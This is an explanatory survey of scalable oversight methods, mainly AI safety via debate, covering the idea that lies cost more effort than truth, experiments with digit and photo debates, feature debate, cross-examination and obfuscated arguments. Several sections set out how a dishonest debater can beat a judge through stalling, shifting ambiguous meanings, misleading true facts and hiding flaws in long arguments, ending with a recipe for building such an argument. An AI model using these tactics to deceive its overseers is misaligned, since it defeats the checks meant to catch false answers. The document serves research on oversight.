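# Oversight methods that assume falsehood costs more effort than truth

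## The assumption that a lie takes more work than the truth

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let a weaker supervisor, usually a person or a smaller model, judge and train a more capable AI system. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as making effective use of limited human supervision during training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues instead emphasized that the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. The field so far consists of proposals, theorems and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, says there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

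One common way to train a model is to have a person pick the best of several answers, then reward the model for answers of that kind. OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced one of the proposals, explains that this method fails when a model's behaviour is too complex for a person to follow, as it may be for an agent that works in computer security or coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Someone who can't tell a right answer from one that merely looks right will reward both, and training then pushes the model towards whatever looks right.

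So the supervisor needs another reason to trust an answer. One candidate is the assumption that a false answer takes more work to build or defend than a true one. If this holds, and a system earns the same reward for any answer that the judge (the person or weaker model deciding what to reward) accepts, then telling the truth earns the reward with less work. Training that favours less work should therefore drift towards true answers, even though nobody has verified them. For a person, "work" means time and concentration. For a model, it can mean reasoning steps or the amount of training needed to find a lie that succeeds, and one can increase without the other.

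### Building, defending and refuting

A model might review a program of a hundred thousand lines and report that it contains no security hole when there is one.

The model can write this false answer in a single sentence, but an honest answer takes more work because the model has to read the code first.

Defending a false answer takes more work. The supervisor may ask what the program does with an overlong password, which function checks the length, and what happens when that check fails. Each reply has to fit the code and all the earlier replies. OpenAI staff noticed this difficulty in an informal game in which two people argued about a photograph that the judge could not see. A liar who had claimed that a cat's eye was a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green around it. To keep the game fair to the liar, OpenAI usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information.

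To refute a false answer, an opponent or the supervisor has to find the flaw, which may take days of work that the liar doesn't have to do.

Arguments about oversight often shift from one of these kinds of effort to another. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". This compares the liar's work with an opponent's, and leaves open whether the honest answer was easy to find. In the program example it was hard to find, and the lie may be hard to refute as well. The truth clearly takes less work than the lie only when it comes to defending the answer.

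### Checking, solving and persuading

Two other assumptions are closely related to the assumption that a lie takes more work than the truth. One is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Computer scientists express this with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in such a time, however long the solution took to find. For example, filling in a hard Sudoku grid may take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute. Irving and colleagues use the two classes as an analogy for tasks that people can do themselves and tasks that they can only judge.

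A wrong sudoku grid takes far less work to produce than a correct one, but it fails as a lie because anyone can check it. Oversight only needs lying to be harder than telling the truth when people can't check the answer directly. Irving and colleagues expect that to happen, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and when a second system points out a flaw, that criticism may also be flawed.

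The other assumption is that judges find the truth more convincing. OpenAI offered an intuition of this sort about a toy experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, suggesting that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the right digit than a wrong one. This concerns the available evidence and the judge's response to it, not effort, since a liar could work hard and fail or hardly work and succeed. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 247 samples in which unaided human judges told lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Someone could accept that lying takes more effort than telling the truth and still worry that judges will believe lies, because a lie that the judge believes does the same damage however much effort it took.

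### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A supervisor with only weak checks can repeat them. If one check exposes a lie with probability p, the lie survives it with probability 1 − p. It survives k independent checks with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.25 and k = 10 this comes to 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

To have an even chance of surviving ten checks, a liar must keep p, the risk of being caught on each check, down to about 6.7%. For a hundred checks, p must be about 0.7%. If lowering p takes work, such as building a fuller cover story with more facts to keep in agreement, then every added check makes the lie take more work, while an honest answerer can go on describing the same facts.

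The formula's weak point is its assumption that the checks are independent. Suppose every check exposes the same quarter of lies and misses the rest. Ten checks then catch 25% of lies, the same as one. Ten questions from a judge with one blind spot may come close to this case. The formula also treats p as fixed, but a system that trains against the checks will tend towards the lies they are worst at catching. It leaves out false alarms too. If each check wrongly flags 5% of true answers, ten checks will flag about 40% of them, so an honest answer is no longer safe from being flagged.

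### Whether lying is harder for people

Most of the direct evidence on the effort of lying comes from psychology. In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) pooled 114 computer-based reaction-time studies with 3,307 participants. In one common design, participants answer simple questions truthfully when the text is one colour and falsely when it is another. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers on average. The gap was 1.26 standard deviations (the measure d, on which 0.8 counts as large), or 1.05 after a correction for unpublished weak results. The usual explanation is that a liar must recall the truth, hold it back, invent something else and avoid contradictions.

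A later meta-analysis also suggests that lying takes more work. In *Does deception involve more cognitive control than truth-telling?*, Sai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) pooled 32 papers with 1,091 participants on two electrical brain signals that researchers associate with mental control. Both signals were stronger during deception, with effect sizes of r = 0.25 and r = 0.51, though the larger figure rests on only seven results. Sai and colleagues also note that few studies examine spontaneous lies.

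That shortage matters because most of these are tiny lies told on instruction. Two older meta-analyses of interviews found almost no difference in response time between lies and truths (d = 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues blame the measurement, since researchers often used stopwatches, recorded few answers and did not ask anyone to hurry. That is a fair objection if the aim is to detect a difference of a tenth of a second. It is less reassuring for oversight, because a supervisor questioning an adviser is much closer to an interview than to a button-pressing task, and a delay too small to catch with a stopwatch is unlikely to deter anyone from lying.

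A supervisor might try to make lying harder by adding a second task, which should hinder liars most if lying uses up mental capacity. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 studies of this idea, with 792 participants, and found the reverse. The added strain slowed truthful answers from 1,019 to 1,054 milliseconds and left lies at about 1,200, so the gap shrank slightly. More targeted pressure seems to work better. Suchotzki and colleagues cite experiments in which unexpected questions, or a request to tell the story backwards, burdened liars in particular. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) reports that truth-tellers typically give more details than liars (d = 0.55), which fits the idea that liars find detail hard to produce.

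Practice may also reduce the extra effort of lying. In *Learning to Lie*, people who had practised lying showed a smaller delay than people who had practised telling the truth, although neither group differed reliably from the controls. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, accepts that deception usually takes more effort but lists thirteen factors, including motivation and incentives, that can weaken or reverse the pattern. Neequaye, in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, is more sceptical and finds that the seven usual justifications for the idea are of variable and unknown strength. The evidence supports a modest increase in effort for an unpractised person lying on the spot, a description that hardly fits a model that has been rewarded for a great many answers.

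### Early evidence from models

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, ran a version of the reaction-time experiment on three language models. The models answered 210 multiple-choice questions while playing a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" with no regard for truth. The researchers counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working out an answer. Truthful answers took 10%, 51% and 68% fewer tokens than lies in the three models. In some of the reasoning, the model identified the correct option, ruled it out and then chose among the others. The bullshitter's answers, which the researchers had expected to use the fewest tokens, also took more than truthful ones.

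Morales and colleagues caution that some of the extra reasoning may have gone into working out the role, or into acting against the models' training in honesty. A larger obstacle to applying the result to oversight is that the questions were easy. Models playing the truth-teller got at least 99.9% of them right. Finding the truth took almost no work, so lying took that work plus an extra step. When finding the truth takes a long search, a system can skip the search and guess.

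Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant losing something, such as a raise they would miss by crediting a colleague's work. Models chose honesty more often when they reasoned first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal activity overturned dishonest choices more often than honest ones. In these tests, dishonest answers seem easy to produce but hard to sustain. But the models were recommending a dishonest act, which is quite different from defending a false statement to a judge.

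### Nonsense is quick to produce and slow to refute

A lie can take a tenth of a second longer to tell than the truth and still take a week to refute. The laboratory evidence that lying takes longer is therefore compatible with the everyday experience that refuting a lie takes more effort than telling it, though the two seem to conflict. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini summed up that experience in a 2013 adage, which says that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Debaters use the name "Gish gallop" for the tactic of making so many weak arguments that the opponent has no time to answer them all.

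Maintainers of open-source software have dealt with this at scale. Seth Larson, who sorts security reports for several projects, complained of AI-written reports that look legitimate at first glance "and thus require time to refute", according to ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also received many such reports and stopped paying for reported flaws. According to Daniel Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports stopped being a problem after curl moved its submissions back to the HackerOne platform in March 2026. Reports now arrive at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them describe confirmed vulnerabilities, which matches or exceeds the share before the surge in AI-written reports. Someone still has to read the rest, though a growing share of those identify ordinary bugs. The ratio in the adage evidently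 depends on who submits the reports, what tools they use and what reward is offered.

### Which cost each proposal relies on

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several ways a weaker system might supervise a stronger one, including debate and prover-verifier games. These two and four related proposals differ in the kind of extra work they assume a lie takes.

| Proposal | How it works | Cost it relies on |
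|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a judge, and one wins what the other loses | Refuting: an equally able opponent can find the flaw cheaply enough |
| Cross-examination | A debater's opponent questions a separate copy of that debater | Defending: separate copies struggle to tell the same false story |
| Debate rules with mathematical guarantees | The rules limit how much work the honest side must do | Refuting, and defending a true answer |
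| Consistency checks | The supervisor compares answers to related questions | Defending: a false answer must agree with many others |
| Required explanations (prover-verifier games) | A stronger system justifies its answer to a weaker checker | Building: a false answer needs a justification that passes |
| Rewarded self-reports | A model earns a reward for an honest account of what it knows and did | Building: a cover story takes more work than a plain account |

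Debate is the method most vulnerable to false arguments that are hard to refute. Its best-studied failure is the obfuscated argument, a false argument with a few flaws that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules meant to prevent this.

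## The 2018 debate proposal

### How the game works

A debate, as Irving and colleagues designed it, has these rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

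The judge might be instructed to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debaters choose their own answers instead of being assigned sides, so a debater that expects to lose with a false answer can give the true one. The debates are for training, and afterwards a user can ask for an answer without one.

Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The debater for Alaska points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debater for Alaska has no reply that would change the judge's mind, it resigns. It can't switch to Hawaii, because it would be admitting that Alaska was not the best answer.

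This exchange leaves out many considerations, such as beaches and prices. All the possible objections and replies form a tree far too large for a person to read. A debate follows a single branch, and Irving and colleagues expect strong opponents to pick the one that settles the question. They compare judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, which is some evidence of who plays better.

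Debates can stay this short only if the judge accepts one exposed flaw as enough to defeat a case, however many other arguments the case contains. In theory, this is a strong defence against the Gish gallop, because a debater who makes twenty bad arguments loses if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one of them.

### The central claim

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this claim empirical, meaning that experiments have to settle whether it holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details the other has missed, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself, will find something close to this equilibrium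 and stay there, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

A lie can take far less work than its refutation, so the effect of training depends on whether the opposing debater refutes the lie and the judge accepts the refutation. If both reliably happen, the liar loses the debate, and training will discourage lying even when it takes no effort.

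This depends on the opponent being good enough. Irving and colleagues note that a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent can't refute, which is one reason to have a model debate a copy of itself. They also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters become honest and gradually lose the ability to point out lies, then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Real training will stop short of a perfect equilibrium, and they admit that their hope for honest behaviour near one is "far from a solid argument".

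In debate, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. If both were rewarded for honesty, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and collect the reward together, because the judge has no independent way to recognize honesty.

### Counting primes

One example in the proposal shows how a short debate can expose a lie about a very long calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add, but has time to test only one number for primality. Alice therefore has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

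| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have avoided a false claim about some number, because when two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. A false total therefore means a false count for one half, then for one quarter, and so on down to a single number. If Alice had told the truth and Bob had accused her anyway, the procedure would have ended at a number she was right about.

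Each halving adds one step, so a range of about a million numbers takes only twenty steps. The debaters' work grows much faster. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes slightly more than 2^(n/2) steps. With n = 100, the judge follows a hundred halvings, while the count takes at least roughly 2^50 steps, or about a thousand trillion.

Alice didn't have to count anything to say "seven". Bob had to know the true counts to tell which half to dispute. The lie therefore took much less work than its refutation, and it failed only because Bob was able to do that work.

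### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues generalize the example with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists generally believe that it is much larger. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play in a debate of polynomial length produces the right answer.

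To see why, let H be the judge's procedure and q the question. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can be sure of winning when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, she has a statement that the judge will accept no matter what Bob replies. A longer debate continues the pattern: there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on. Computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can take this form, with a polynomial number of turns. Two perfect debaters can then solve the problem by taking turns choosing the statements. For instance, they could find out whether the first player can win a game of Go with a limited number of turns by playing one game, while the judge checks the rules and counts the score.

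The theorem assumes perfect play, with debaters who have unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. It therefore assumes that an opponent will find every flaw, which the paper's central claim leaves to experiment. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they propose rules that reduce this work.

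Researchers still assume all-powerful debaters when they want to study separately how much work the judge has to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. It proves that if efficient debate can settle a question, some debate can settle it with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. In one of the paper's protocols, a debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the opponent points to a step that is wrong. For a computation of about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and three give its result and its two inputs. The judge reads very little, but one debater still has to write out a million results, and the other has to know which of them is false.

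The halving method can also check a long simulation, with Alice stating the result at the midpoint and Bob disputing one half, but only if each step has a single correct outcome. When steps are random, a liar can choose outcomes that are each plausible but extremely improbable together. For example, if a liar claims that a fair coin landed heads a hundred times, no single toss is suspicious. The opponent could object to the total in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a giveaway always exists. Fixing the random choices in advance would make the theorem hold, but they think realistic systems probably couldn't learn the resulting game.

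### A debate about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The digits are easy to recognize, so they let the debaters see more of the image than the judge instead of making them cleverer. They trained a neural network, the judge, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

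In the debate, both players saw the full image and took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge until it had six, or four in the shorter version. One player argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a false one. Neither could fake a pixel, though the liar could select misleading ones. Before each move, a search program ran 10,000 trial continuations and used the judge's reactions to pick the best pixel. The players did not learn from experience.

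Irving and colleagues played the game with and without a commitment. With a commitment, the liar had to name a false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one. Without it, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, no commitment | Honest player's wins, with commitment |
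|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference even though the liar could choose the most promising lie. For every image, the experimenters played a game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. (They averaged each lie over three runs to reduce the effect of luck.)

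Commitment helps the honest player, who can then aim all three pixels at the one false digit the liar has claimed. Otherwise, those pixels have to count against all nine false digits, and the liar can wait to see which one fits the revealed pixels. In a game that Irving and colleagues illustrate, the true digit was 5 and the liar claimed 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, where the 5 looked like a 6. The honest player answered with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have none. If the liar had not committed to 6, they could then have tried another digit with a stroke in that corner.

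Commitment works similarly in a verbal debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which a critic claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. By calling it the first mistake, the critic has accepted everything before it, so when the defender shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, the critic can't start rejecting those results one after another.

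In the digit game, lying put a player at a disadvantage because it left fewer options. Both players had the same amount of search for each move, so the experiment gives no evidence that lies took more computation to produce. It measured how often lies succeeded, which is what training would respond to.

The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules were partly to blame. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels.

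### Cat or dog, with one pixel

Irving and colleagues built a website for an informal, verbal version of this game, in which the players argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can say anything and draw rectangles to show what they mean, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each player may reveal one pixel of the photograph per game.

The one-pixel limit is less restrictive than it seems, because the players can agree on many facts without revealing anything. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect accepted her claim.

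A sample game in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) is about a photograph of a puppy. The honest player marks a long, floppy ear, and the liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replies that part of the head would then have to be where there is only brick. The liar says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player answers that the edge of the bricks should then run through a certain rectangle, which is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

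The honest player won most of these informal games, but this may be due more to human limits than to the rules. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that a judge can ruin the game by giving both players fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. An honest player can read them off the photograph, while a human liar may struggle to invent them that quickly. An AI system may have no such difficulty, in which case the test would not help the judge identify the liar.

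Debate can also fail because of the judge. In an informal debate about a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, so the organizers let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, as an intuition, that debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of those below it. Nobody knew on which side of the threshold most people would fall. If a judge already believes a lie and won't reconsider, the liar hardly has to defend it. Researchers have since tested debate more systematically, with both people and language models.

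### Debates that favour the liar

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model that they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the true answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, N each. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each feature, but ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is e and the debaters answered a and b, the first debater's score is

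|e − b| − |e − a|,

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. With an estimate of 0.9, a debater who answered 1 scores 0.8 against an opponent who answered 0.

In this model, debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. A dishonest debater can therefore defend a false answer only by selecting facts that mislead. The scarce resource is the judge's patience, which limits the number of turns.

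When the true answer depends on at most N features, it wins because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey show this with a question about whether K features all hold. Suppose K is ten and all ten hold. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the liar, who answers that they don't all hold, can spend every turn on irrelevant features. If each feature is as likely to hold as not, a judge who has seen eight of them gives the true answer a probability of only 1/4.

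But if one of the ten features failed, an honest debater could prove it by revealing that feature. It therefore takes much more effort to defend a true claim that everything holds than to refute a false one. The claim that a program has no security holes is of this kind, because it is true only if every part of the program is safe.

A liar can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which a rare problem would make the answer "no" unless an equally rare fix is present. Both are present in the world under debate. When the liar reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Some problems can be explained away only by revealing several features. If each of these takes three turns to answer and both debaters have twelve turns, the honest debater can answer only four, and a fifth goes unanswered. The rule that one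 exposed flaw defeats a case does not help, because every fact the liar reveals is true.

On other questions, the judge keeps changing sides. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features hold, and the judge expects most of them not to. Every time a debater reveals one that does, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer, so whoever speaks last has a great advantage. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order of speaking as a test. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The digit experiment fits this rule. Without a commitment, the honest player in the four-pixel game won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With a commitment, it won 83.8% of the time when moving first and 86.7% when moving second.

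Feature debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence that the judge can add up, but the number of turns still matters. Suppose three facts favour a lie with a weight of 2 each, and forty favour the truth with a weight of 0.5 each. The full evidence supports the truth by 20 to 6, but after three turns each the lie leads by 6 to 1.5, and the truth overtakes it only on the thirteenth turn. Good debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, so a judge who knows how many relevant facts remain can at least work out how far the estimate might still move.

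These reversals happen partly because the debaters can only reveal features. Unlike debaters in the 2018 game, they can't make broader claims that they then have to stand by. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate. If the liar in the ten-feature example had to name a feature that fails, the honest debater could reveal it and win in one turn. Halving the list would settle the odd-or-even question much as it settles the prime count, because a false answer about the whole list requires a false answer about one half of it. The honest debater would still have to work out which half has the false answer, and might not have enough computing power to do so.

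## Human debates on physics questions and the obfuscated argument

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing whether, in practice, an honest debater can find the false part of an opponent's case. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which people played all the roles. The debaters knew more physics than the judge and stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

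The team wanted rules under which an expert does best by being honest with a layperson. Rules that made human experts honest might also work for models. If a human expert could still succeed by lying, a more capable model probably could too.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably, that clever judges often got wrong, and that no single argument would settle.

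Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. They then brought in clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. Because they ran debates, looked for what went wrong and changed the rules, they mostly describe failures rather than report success rates.

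### Cheap tactics and the rules against them

The liar's simplest tactic was to avoid the question. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The liar asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question. This took almost no work, and judges found it hard to keep track of which questions were still open.

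The team responded with a fixed format. In each round, both debaters state two to four claims at the same time and then list objections to each other's claims, with a 250-character limit on each step. The next round is about one disputed objection, and the rounds continue until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a liar can no longer win by changing the subject.

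Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and a liar with that choice could keep the debate on irrelevant points forever. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) describes a later rule that makes debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Filan, Barnes said this favours honesty because an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, expose the mistake and win the points back. A liar can't recover the points by attacking a sound argument, because there is no mistake to find.

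Liars could also mislead the judge using only true claims, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. Attacking any single claim then didn't help the honest debater. The revised rules therefore add a question to every round about which answer is better given all the claims, and the honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round. Both debaters must also build a case of their own, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked the liar's.

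Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring to discourage exaggerated confidence. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a liar gives it 99.99%. The claim will be true 98% of the time, and each time the liar's answer will look better. Debaters who care only about how often they win will therefore exaggerate. The new rule deducts many points for being nearly certain of something false, so a debater expects the highest score from stating its real estimate.

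### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

The fixed format made ambiguity more useful to liars, because 250 characters left little room to define terms. A liar could make an ambiguous claim and also say that it proved the answer. The claim was true on one reading, but it would have proved the answer only on another reading, which was false.

In one debate, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it floating in a tub, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't change. The liar used whichever meaning suited the claim the honest debater was attacking. The honest debater could object that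 the meaning had changed, but judges found this hard to follow. Judges also couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

Barnes and colleagues answered with cross-examination, an idea that came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss. It works as follows:

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant.
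3. The copy answers without knowing what has happened in the debate since.
4. The opponent can repeat the question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and show the judge any of the answers.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" included the air. If they usually say it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually say it includes the air, the honest debater replies that the air escapes instead of sinking. If they contradict each other, the judge can see the contradiction. A copy might also refuse to answer, and the team hoped that quoting the refusal would then be enough.

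The liar must therefore either fix every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a definite false statement to attack, or risk contradicting a copy of itself. The copies can't coordinate, so if each picks one of two meanings at random, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%.

Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need. The list would have been impossibly long, since an opponent could take the debate in so many directions. Under cross-examination, debaters still have to commit to details, but only to the ones that turn out to matter.

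Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. Suppose a liar misreports a computation whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. Under the 2018 rules, the liar could describe those states vaguely and reinterpret them later. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the liar for any single bit of a state. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

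People can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes. One let a debater who got a surprising answer return to the original statement and replay the debate from there, which required good faith on both sides. In another, which the team hadn't yet tried, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement would answer the same question. A reader pointed out that even two honest teammates might give different answers if the question were obscure enough.

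Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A lying model does best if its copies agree with each other and its opponent can't predict them, but its opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They think such a game has no equilibrium, so the models might never settle on a strategy.

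### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination makes a liar reveal what it is thinking. This is no help if the liar doesn't know where its own argument goes wrong.

Barnes met this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

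Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

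In the prime-counting debate from the 2018 proposal, Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. Barnes and colleagues instead consider debaters who know the true total but can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate in larger ones. The liar adds a little to the total and spreads the excess so that every part looks plausible. The honest debater then has to guess which half to dispute at each step. If the liar adds eight, with one extra number in each of eight small ranges, twenty guesses lead to one of about a million such ranges, and the chance that it contains an error is about 1 in 131,000.

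### Does RSA-2048 have any factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that was published as a factoring challenge. A computer can show that such a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater does this by presenting the result of a test and a proof that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors and supports this with two claims:

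1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The two claims can't both be true, because the number has factors. The liar chooses X so that each claim seems about equally likely to be false. For this to work, both claims must cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, a limit that Barnes and Christiano leave out. One factor lies above the square root and the other below it, so without the limit the honest debater would know which claim was false.

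With the limit, the honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range until only the factor was left. The honest debater therefore has to guess, and the debate almost certainly ends in a small range that contains no factor.

According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the challenge, nobody had factored RSA-2048 as of 1 December 2026. The longest challenge numbers factored by then had 270 digits, and the site estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work. RSA-2048 may not stay unfactored for long. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The example would work equally well with any other problem whose solution is easy to check but too hard to find.

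### How to hide one flaw among a thousand steps

A liar can build an obfuscated argument for any false claim F without knowing anything about factoring. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the liar picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claims both A and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

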